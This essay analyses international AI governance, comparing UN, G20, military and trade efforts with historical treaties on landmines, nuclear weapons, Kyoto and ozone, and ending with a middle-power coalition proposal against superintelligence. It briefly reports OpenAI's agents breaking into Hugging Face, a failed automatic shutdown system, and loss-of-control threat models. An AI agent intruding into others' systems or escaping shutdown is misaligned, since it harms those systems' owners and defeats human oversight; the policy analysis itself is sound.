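A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with no single body above them. Climate policy is a common example, in which none of the institutions can give orders to the others. States negotiate under a UN convention, a scientific body assesses the evidence, several funds pay for projects, and networks of cities and banks work alongside them.

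The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes dividing AI governance among several bodies, because explaining the science to governments, setting rules for armies and widening access in poor countries require different expertise. Tasks that need broad support can go to the UN, while a few like-minded states can take on those that need speed or technical ability. Governments can also start with nonbinding declarations, which matters because Carnegie expected treaties on many AI issues to be impossible in the short and medium term.

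Another advantage of a regime complex is that cooperation can continue when one body fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five bodies has a 30% chance of agreeing on a useful safety standard. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one body succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if all five would fail for the same reason, such as an American refusal to cooperate, five bodies are hardly better than one. The resilience of a regime complex therefore depends on whether its bodies need the cooperation of the same states.

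In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also favour improving the existing bodies over building a central one. They call the present system weak because its parts mostly work in isolation. They report that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the organisation to implement it. They also note that every G20 member endorses fairness in AI, yet the EU restricts facial recognition in the name of fairness while China allows systems that identify people's ethnicity.

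Even when each body in a regime complex works well, a lack of coordination can lead to duplicated work, conflicting rules or neglected problems. Governments can also forum shop, choosing the body whose rules suit them best or founding a new one. Carnegie considers cyberspace a warning, because discord among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented.

These drawbacks are more serious for catastrophic misuse, which is close to a weakest-link problem, than for the labelling of AI-generated images, where conflicting rules mean more paperwork and some unlabelled fakes. Roberts and colleagues themselves suggest that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States may be enough to reduce the key risks, because so few places can build advanced AI. Their theory explains how cooperation can continue while great powers quarrel, but it does not show that cooperation without those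 powers would affect AI developers in those countries.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN has the broadest membership. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region. The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes the meeting as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society.

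Both powers could therefore take part, but the United States kept its distance, sending a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth. At the Security Council's discussion of frontier AI risks on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. The UN can probably keep hosting discussions on those terms, but it is unlikely to gain authority over American companies.

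According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But its chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That decision probably makes the panel easier for the US and Chinese governments to tolerate, but it also means the panel gives developers no advice.

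The dialogue moves slowly compared with the technology. The panel found that the amount of software work AI agents can do doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The dialogue meets next in May 2027, ten months after Geneva. At that rate, agents will be able to do roughly three to six times as much software work by then. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any later session.

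The panel can work faster. By September it had published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A government without its own testing body can learn a lot from such an account. But the panel cannot make a company change its tests, and no developer appears to have changed its conduct because of the panel or the dialogue.

Universal membership also affects which problems get attention. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' choice is understandable for countries with little computing power. Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). An oversight body that offered such countries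 only restrictions would struggle to win their support.

### Declarations without American or Chinese signatures

In November 2025 the United States did not attend the G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join the leaders' declaration, which the summit adopted anyway. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes the declaration's AI passages as mainly about development. The leaders called for human-centred AI, trustworthy data governance, digital public infrastructure and help for poorer countries. The declaration is not binding, and a developer could follow all of its AI provisions without changing how it trains or tests a frontier model.

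Middle powers have also led the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands started the series in 2023, and Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about 60 countries endorsed each of the first two outcome documents, but only 35 endorsed the third at the summit, not including the United States or China. Spain's foreign ministry has since listed 45 endorsing countries in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), still without either power.

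Horowitz and Kahn see the fall in support as a sign of wider geopolitical division, especially between the United States and Europe. Governments that are unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign a statement it might oppose. If that is right, the absence of a great power can also keep others away. Horowitz and Kahn still want middle powers to continue regardless of whether the United States and China take part, because armies are adopting AI quickly and need to learn from one another. The summits may be useful for that, but they deal with how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop frontier models, and their outcome documents are unenforceable.

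A text signed by both the United States and China is not necessarily stronger. Both countries signed the statement that followed the 2026 summit in New Delhi, along with 84 others, but it contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

A great power can also do more to obstruct an agreement from inside a body than from outside. Members of the CCW, a UN convention that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and other conventional weapons, make decisions by consensus. In November 2026 they tried to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or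 legal status. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition.

Governments that leave out the great powers avoid this veto and can agree on stronger wording, but that wording does not apply to the states whose conduct matters most.

### The September call for control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal directly addressing frontier AI development. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published the appeal the next day with 21 countries.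 At that point, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
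- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

The appeal comes much closer to addressing the hard problems than the G20 declaration or the REAIM documents, but it creates no duties. Eight of the original 20 countries are EU members, where the AI Act already requires developers to test the most capable models. The other twelve could pass their own laws, and whether they do will show how seriously they meant the appeal. The Netherlands could do more than most because of its authority over ASML. The leaders did not commit to using that or any other leverage to get what they asked for.

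Two of the companies concerned support parts of this agenda. At the Security Council meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for faster incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei proposed verification systems and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Common rules would also apply to their competitors, so the companies may want them for commercial reasons. The main resistance at the meeting came from the US government.

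In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised to have mechanisms for shutting their systems down, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the initiative lacks enforcement power. The initiative still went further than the September call, which obtained no promise from the developers themselves. But OpenAI already had an urgent reason to improve its shutdown system, because its automatic one had failed in September. It is therefore hard to credit Macron's initiative with any change in how the company operates.

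### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China are also building groups of their own. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The founding declaration is nonbinding. The group's most concrete project is a planned tracking system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

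That programme does not cover how companies test or release models. In principle, a group that includes important suppliers to the chip industry could make safety a condition for buying the most advanced chips. But the United States leads the group, and the other members currently have little leverage over Washington. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private expert discussion in which participants said that, after the government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

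China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, and it will probably be based in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to help other countries build their own AI capabilities. Participants in the same discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and said it was more about appearances than clear commitments.

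The participants also observed that China had helped other countries build capacity more through open-source model releases than through diplomacy. If WAICO encourages such releases, it will give poorer countries cheaper and more independent access to AI, but it could also make it harder for Beijing to stop its companies from publishing the most dangerous models. Some Chinese developers have already become less open and release their models in stages, but the participants attributed this to commercial pressure.

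Flexible membership allowed Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU to join Pax Silica in June and still support tougher oversight when their leaders signed the September call. But it also lets a government satisfy its own voters by calling for mandatory testing while it works with Washington on a programme that does not require it. Several participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would further split the discussion of AI governance into two camps.

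### AI clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements might help smaller countries make AI rules enforceable, because they are legally binding and a member can often bring a formal complaint against another that breaks them. So far, however, their AI clauses have been weak. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand promised only to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for the responsible use of AI. A government can probably keep that promise by making some effort, regardless of what its companies do.

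The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is working on a broader digital agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the agreement's aim as common rules on digital trade and trusted flows of data across borders. These rules could make it easier for a company in Vietnam to sell software in Malaysia, but they would not regulate how frontier models are trained.

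Trade law can protect companies from inspection. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, bars a member from requiring another member's companies to hand over the source code of mass-market software in order to sell it there. The United States and China are not members, so the clause does not directly protect their developers. But countries that want the power to examine models, as the EU has under the AI Act, should be careful about copying such clauses into new agreements.

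The table compares these efforts. Its last column counts only changes that are hard to explain by a company's other reasons for acting.

| Body or text | Missing power | Binding on its members? | Covers frontier model development? | Clear change by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Neither, but the US opposes global governance | No | As a subject of study and discussion | None |
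| G20 declaration, 2025 | United States | No | No | None |
| REAIM document, 2026 | Both | No | No | None |
| September call, 2026 | Both | No | Yes | None |
| Pax Silica | China | No | No | None |
| WAICO | United States | It has a founding agreement but no clear commitments on AI | No | None |
| ASEAN digital agreement | Both | Yes, once in force | No | None |

Timing partly explains the last column, because most of these efforts are less than a year old. A company also may not say why it changed a practice. But only the September call contains a specific request to developers about frontier models, and no developer's home government signed it.

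### Whether norms have to come first

Defenders of this fragmented system can reply that it is too early to judge it by the table. Before governments write binding rules, they usually have to agree on what counts as an incident, how to measure a dangerous capability and what a careful company would do. Once enough people accept the answers, companies adopt them to avoid criticism and legislators copy them into law. Konstantinos Komaitis, who wrote the Atlantic Council's analysis of the G20 declaration, argues that such norms are "sticky" and rarely change to suit latecomers, however powerful. On this view, the United States may have to accept standards that others wrote without it.

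In frontier AI, for example, a voluntary practice became law within about two years of the 2024 Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Among other things, they promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice has similar requirements. The summit was only partly responsible, since a few companies already had frameworks before it.

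Yet this happened with considerable American involvement. The US government took part in Seoul, and many of the companies were American. The promise became binding because California could legislate for companies on its own territory and the EU could set conditions for entering its large market. The example supports the view that norms can come before law, but gives much less support to the idea that governments with neither a frontier developer nor a large market can make such norms binding by themselves.

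Those governments may gain more from shared methods than from shared principles. At the Geneva dialogue, Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Chatham House considers this achievable even amid rising geopolitical tension because the work is technical. It accepts that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, and expects other countries to benefit most. The International Network of testing bodies already does some of this work.

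Compatible reports could help a little with the hard problems. If one developer's agents misbehave in Australia, Japan and Germany, each government may see only a minor fault. Officials who use the same definitions and share their reports could recognise a pattern and would have better evidence to put to the developer or its home government.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and argues for working with fragmentation. It predicts that governance will increasingly emerge where people use AI, such as in banks, hospitals and city governments. That is plausible for discrimination in lending or errors in diagnosis, because the organisation using the system can test it and stop using it. It is much less plausible for loss of control, which could begin before any bank or hospital has the model.

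The defenders' argument also assumes there is enough time. Going from a voluntary promise to law in two years is fast by diplomatic standards, but at the rate the UN panel reported, the software work that agents can do would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in that time. Rules based on today's tests could be out of date when they take effect.

Still, a government with power over developers may change its mind suddenly, for example after a serious incident. If Congress passed one of the bills now before it, the new American regulator would need definitions, tests and reporting forms at once, and it could save months by adopting ones that other countries had already tried.

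## Earlier treaties made without the most powerful states

Governments have several times tried to control a weapon or a pollutant without the states that mattered most. The results range from partial success with landmines to almost no change in nuclear arsenals. By contrast, the leading producers of ozone-depleting chemicals joined the Montreal Protocol early.

| Treaty | Agreed | Powerful states outside its limits | Parties |
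|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | None for long | 198 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan | 162 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | United States (never ratified), China (no binding target) | 192 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states | More than 70 |

### The Mine Ban Treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or disturbs it, and can kill civilians long after a war has ended. A 1997 treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten. The United States wanted to keep mines for the Korean peninsula and never joined. According to *Authority in the Breach*, the negotiators accepted such absences because they expected a strict treaty without some states to achieve more than a weak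 one with wider support.

Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty created a new social standard, which also changed the behaviour of non-members, including the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book more cautiously says that some non-members have partly adopted the norm.

The decline in the mine trade is the best evidence for Bower's argument. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, credits the campaign and the stigma the treaty created with a near-total halt in trade since the mid-1990s. At least nine non-members, including the United States, China and Russia, formally suspended exports. From its first edition in 1999 until late 2024, the Monitor did not conclusively document any transfer between states. Production also fell. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as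 40 have stopped, including four non-members (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). Of the twelve countries still listed as producers, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines.

The fall in stockpiles is weaker evidence than it seems. Human Rights Watch's *Landmine stockpiles and their destruction* (2019) cites a 1999 estimate that 108 countries had stockpiled more than 250 million mines. Members have since destroyed over 55 million, a solid achievement. Landmine Monitor estimates that non-members' stocks fell from about 160 million to less than 50 million. But it once estimated China's stock alone at 110 million, and in 2014 China said that it had fewer than five million. Correcting that estimate could explain nearly the whole fall among non-members, even if China destroyed no mines.

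The treaty's record on mine use is good until about 2022. Global Issues, citing Landmine Monitor, reports that 15 states probably used antipersonnel mines in 1999, compared with only two, Myanmar and Russia, in 2008–2009. By 2014 almost all of the 36 states outside the treaty were following its key provisions, according to Landmine Monitor's *Banning Antipersonnel Mines* (2014). Landmine Monitor (2018) documented new use by only one government, Myanmar's.

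American conduct followed the treaty fairly closely for two decades, although presidents kept changing the policy. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that after the treaty took effect, the United States used antipersonnel mines in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and paid more for mine clearance than any other country. President Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, and President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. President Biden restored the limit in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025, the Department of War (2025) adopted an interim policy that lets senior commanders authorise the use of mines anywhere in the world.

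The treaty was only partly responsible for the earlier restraint. The United States suspended exports in 1992, five years before governments agreed the treaty, so the campaign must have had some influence by itself. The December 2025 policy still forbids American forces to use mines that stay dangerous indefinitely, and requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days. Part of this rule comes from a weaker agreement, a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which the United States, China and Russia have all joined. The negotiators of 1997 may have been right to prefer a strict treaty, but the protocol limits these three states, which the 1997 treaty never bound.

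The stigma against mines also had to outweigh only a small military advantage. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that far more efficient weapons were available and that watching a minefield around the clock would take many people. That December, Estonia's commander told parliament that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson calls it the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries are close to Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and they said that its invasion of Ukraine had made the region more dangerous. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of the risk to civilians. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten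 des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to manufacture millions of mines. Ukraine, which remains a member, has told the UN that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow this.

Russia's conduct undid part of the treaty's work. It contaminated large areas of Ukraine with mines and persuaded other governments that it was no longer safe to keep their promise. But members had already destroyed 55 million mines and teams had cleared fields in Mozambique, and Russia's conduct did not reverse either achievement.

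Casualty figures are also mixed. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and fewer than ten a day in 2013. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties rose to 19 a day in 2025, or 6,929 for the year, and that 84% of the victims were civilians. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of the total. But armed groups that no treaty binds laid many of the mines, which were often homemade, and part of Syria's increase came from civilians returning to old battlefields. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the area of land cleared or released as safe fell in 2025.

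### The nuclear ban

Campaigners hoped to repeat this with nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, or letting another state station them on their territory. It took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and France immediately announced that they did not intend to ever join. No NATO member has joined, since the alliance relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence.

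The treaty's clearest measurable effect is on finance. In 2018 ABP, the pension fund of Dutch public employees, decided to sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons, even though the Netherlands had voted against the treaty. ICAN, which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, regularly count the banks and funds with substantial stakes in these companies or loans to them. The number fell from 287 in their 2024 report to 260 in their 2025 report, but the value of the shares and bonds that such investors held rose from $477 billion to $514 billion.

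The rise in value partly reflects higher share prices for arms companies, so it does not prove that investors became keener on nuclear weapons. But it suggests that the companies can still raise money easily. When one pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them. The companies' main customers are governments, which buy the weapons for security and do not mind if a supplier has a bad reputation.

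Supporters also point to a change in what governments say about nuclear weapons. The treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats in June 2022, after Russia had made several. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The members' statement may have helped, but fear of the war in Ukraine gave the G20 a strong separate reason, and many governments had treated the use of nuclear weapons as taboo for decades.

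The nuclear-armed states have not disarmed as the treaty demands. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and 12,200 at the start of 2025. The fall came mostly from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. Over the same period, China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to at least 600, and all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their weapons. Much larger reductions came earlier, from a peak of roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and decisions that each made alone.

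A single outsider matters far more to a ban on nuclear weapons than to a ban on landmines. If eight of the nine nuclear-armed states disarmed, the ninth could still destroy several cities within hours, and its rivals would have a strong reason to rearm. The treaty might make a government hesitate to threaten nuclear use, but it has no means of protecting its members if a government does so anyway.

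### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 dealt with greenhouse gases, a total-effort problem. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no binding targets. Before negotiators agreed the text, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that set limits for the United States but none for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

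*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied with their targets, nine of them only with the help of emission allowances from abroad. Some of this success was luck, because emissions in Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries had collapsed along with their industries in the 1990s, before the protocol could have had any effect.

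Global emissions still rose steeply. The figures below are approximate and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, in billions of tonnes.

| | 1990 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.1 | 5.3 | +0.2 |
| China | 2.5 | 9.8 | +7.3 |
| Rest of the world | 15.2 | 19.9 | +4.7 |
| World | 22.8 | 35.0 | +12.2 |

China accounts for about three-fifths of the increase. Its emissions grew by more than the European Union's total emissions in 1990, so the EU could not have offset that growth even by burning no fuel. The United States mattered more for not cutting its emissions than for increasing them. Its target would have been about 4.7 billion tonnes, 7% below its 1990 level.

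Some of the emissions that members avoided moved elsewhere. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr compared countries' domestic emissions with the emissions produced worldwide to make the goods they consumed. They estimated that a Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, but found no fall in the emissions caused by its consumption, because it imported more. If they are right, factories outside the protocol cancelled much of the benefit just by filling members' orders.

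The Kyoto Protocol did give China a financial reason to cut some emissions. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, companies in rich countries could fund projects that cut emissions in poorer ones and count the resulting credits towards their own targets. China earned more of these credits than any other country. Many of the projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, so it is hard to know how much the mechanism reduced emissions.

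Canada was far from meeting its target and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Its environment minister argued that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters. States that later withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty also justified leaving by pointing to the conduct of states outside it. Governments may give this reason partly to excuse a decision they wanted to make anyway, but they can give it only because powerful states stayed out.

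### Why outsiders joined the Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s and 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the production and consumption of these gases, and later to phase them out. The United States, home to the largest producer, DuPont, was among the first to ratify. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had also joined by the time the protocol took effect in January 1989. The protocol could not have taken effect without large economies, because it required ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

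The American government joined the Montreal Protocol because it expected the United States to benefit. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites official estimates that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, American cuts would have brought benefits of almost $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, the estimates that Sunstein uses put the American cost at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. Later research would make the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases look much greater, but the government of the time expected the country to gain from Montreal and lose from Kyoto.

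Bringing in everyone else was harder. Without a penalty, a country could have stayed out, kept making cheap CFCs and sold them to others, while benefiting from the cuts that members had paid for. Article 4 of the protocol removed much of this advantage. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the same limits.

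The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why this changed the incentive to join. When few countries have joined, a new member loses its trade with the many outside, so a country does better to stay out until there are enough members that staying out would lose it most of its trade. Between these two situations is a tipping point, after which each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest.

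A simple version shows where the tipping point lies. Suppose a country trades with n others of equal size, k of which have joined. Complying costs it c more than it gains from its own cuts, and it loses t for each trading partner on the other side of the divide. If it joins, it loses c + t(n − k). If it stays out, it loses tk. Joining is therefore better once

k > n/2 + c/(2t).

With 100 trading partners, a net cost of 10 and a loss of 0.25 per partner, the tipping point is 70 members. If the loss per partner is only 0.1, the tipping point rises to 100, so the threat never works. Real countries differ in size, so the entry of the United States or the European Community had far more effect than that of a small state. The early entry of the leading producers therefore mattered a great deal.

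Barrett also stresses that a threat to restrict trade must be credible, since it hurts those who carry it out. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to follow through. If they had kept buying from non-parties, factories would have moved abroad and the ozone layer would have benefited little, as happened with carbon under Kyoto.

The restrictions worked alongside financial help and longer deadlines. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, had good reason to fear for its markets and joined in 1992. China and India refused to join until the rich members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. The threat and the money would each probably have achieved less alone, though nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

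By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Parties have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

Membership did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2013. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. After the findings became public, emissions fell again. Foreign scientists could detect the emissions without China's permission because the gas drifts across borders.

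### Which conditions carry over to AI

Stigma worked best against landmines, which have identifiable victims and only modest military value. Frontier models have millions of satisfied users, and the US and Chinese governments consider them vital to national power. Campaigners could hardly stigmatize AI itself, but they might have more success with particular acts, such as publishing the weights of a model that gives real help in making a pathogen. Moonshot removed hacking material from its model as public fear grew, which suggests that at least one Chinese company cares how the public sees such a release.

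AI companies are probably also more sensitive to their reputation than the makers of nuclear weapons. They sell to hospitals, schools and the general public as well as to governments, and they need large amounts of new capital every year. A pension fund that refused to invest in a careless developer would have limited effect, because other investors could take its place, but customers who left would be harder to replace. This pressure is weaker on open-weight developers, which have fewer paying customers to lose.

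The larger difficulty is that a single remaining developer could still make a catastrophic attack possible. If nine of ten equally active states stop laying mines, the number of new mines falls by about nine-tenths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten AI developers has a 10% chance per year of publishing a model that makes a catastrophic attack possible. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 65%. If stigma persuades nine of them never to do it but has no effect on the tenth, the yearly chance falls to 10%. Yet over ten years, the chance that the tenth publishes such a model is again about 65%, and nobody can recall a published model. Stigma therefore gains time, which is valuable only if someone uses it to build defences or bring in the last developer.

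Loss of control is closer to the climate case because each developer adds to the total risk, so pressure that reaches only some companies would still do some good. But emissions cause damage gradually, and governments can see the trend and respond. A single developer that lost control of a sufficiently capable system could cause a disaster by itself, so nuclear weapons may become a better comparison than carbon emissions as models improve.

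States outside a treaty can also lead its members to leave. Russia's neighbours left the mine ban treaty when they felt threatened, although their own generals had recently said they could do without mines. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI would be under much greater pressure. A promise of restraint backed only by reputation is therefore likely to fail during a race, when it is needed most.

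The Montreal Protocol is the most attractive precedent, but its success depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks. DuPont and its competitors could develop substitutes for CFCs and go on selling refrigerants, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. Violations were also detectable, as when air samples taken in Korea revealed secret production of CFC-11 in another country. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air. Large data centres are visible from space, but an observer can't tell from satellite images what a company is training inside or how carefully.

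Most importantly, the US government concluded that it would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has concluded this about slowing frontier AI. A serious incident could change their views, as new evidence on skin cancer and the ozone hole changed the US view in the 1980s. Research that clarifies the danger to the developer's own country might therefore influence a great power more than another declaration.

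Countries without frontier developers could still threaten to restrict trade, and some proposals for AI rely on this, but they would start from a much weaker position than the members of the Montreal Protocol did. Barrett argues that joining is worthwhile only when members account for well over half of the trade that an outsider would lose. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so other countries cannot reach that threshold by withholding their own AI products. They would need to withhold something that both powers want and cannot soon replace, such as access to the European market or the machines that make advanced chips, and keep withholding it while the two largest economies retaliated.

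## A proposed coalition of middle powers against superintelligence

The leaders who signed the September call did not commit any leverage to it. By contrast, a proposal by Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti, from the AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture, would have middle powers use trade, and force as a last resort, to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The middle powers would start without the United States or China.

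The reasoning begins with *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper from the same group. It argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow until it can overpower every other state. As Katzke and Futerman also warn, a rival may attack first, or the leader may lose control of its AI. Otherwise, the leader may dominate the world. If progress levels off before AI can automate research, the paper finds the future much harder to predict, and the case for drastic measures is weaker.

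A middle power has little chance of winning such a race. Its traditional alternative is to back a great power and hope for good treatment afterwards, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The patron would have to finish first, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. If these outcomes were independent and had hypothetical chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, all three would happen about a third of the time. Even then, the smaller state would have no remedy if the winner ignored its sovereignty.

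### How the agreement would work

The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. A government could therefore sign early at little cost, because it would owe nothing until enough others had joined. After that, three kinds of pressure would apply:

- Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of non-members' AI services.
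- The agreement would set red lines for dangerous research outside its verification system, which the authors take largely from the draft treaty discussed in the next section but one. Crossing successive lines would bring tighter export controls, targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that in extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence against it.

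All members would impose each penalty together. An outsider would know in advance which penalties a given step would bring, and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

The self-defence clause is the most doubtful part. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far this covers an attack that has not begun. Members can agree among themselves that a training run is an imminent attack, but the United States and China would probably regard a strike on a data centre as an act of war. The group had judged nuclear threats an unreliable deterrent to AI development, because no government can define exactly which advance would trigger retaliation, or carry out the threat gradually. Escalating penalties avoid these problems at the milder stages but not at the most severe.

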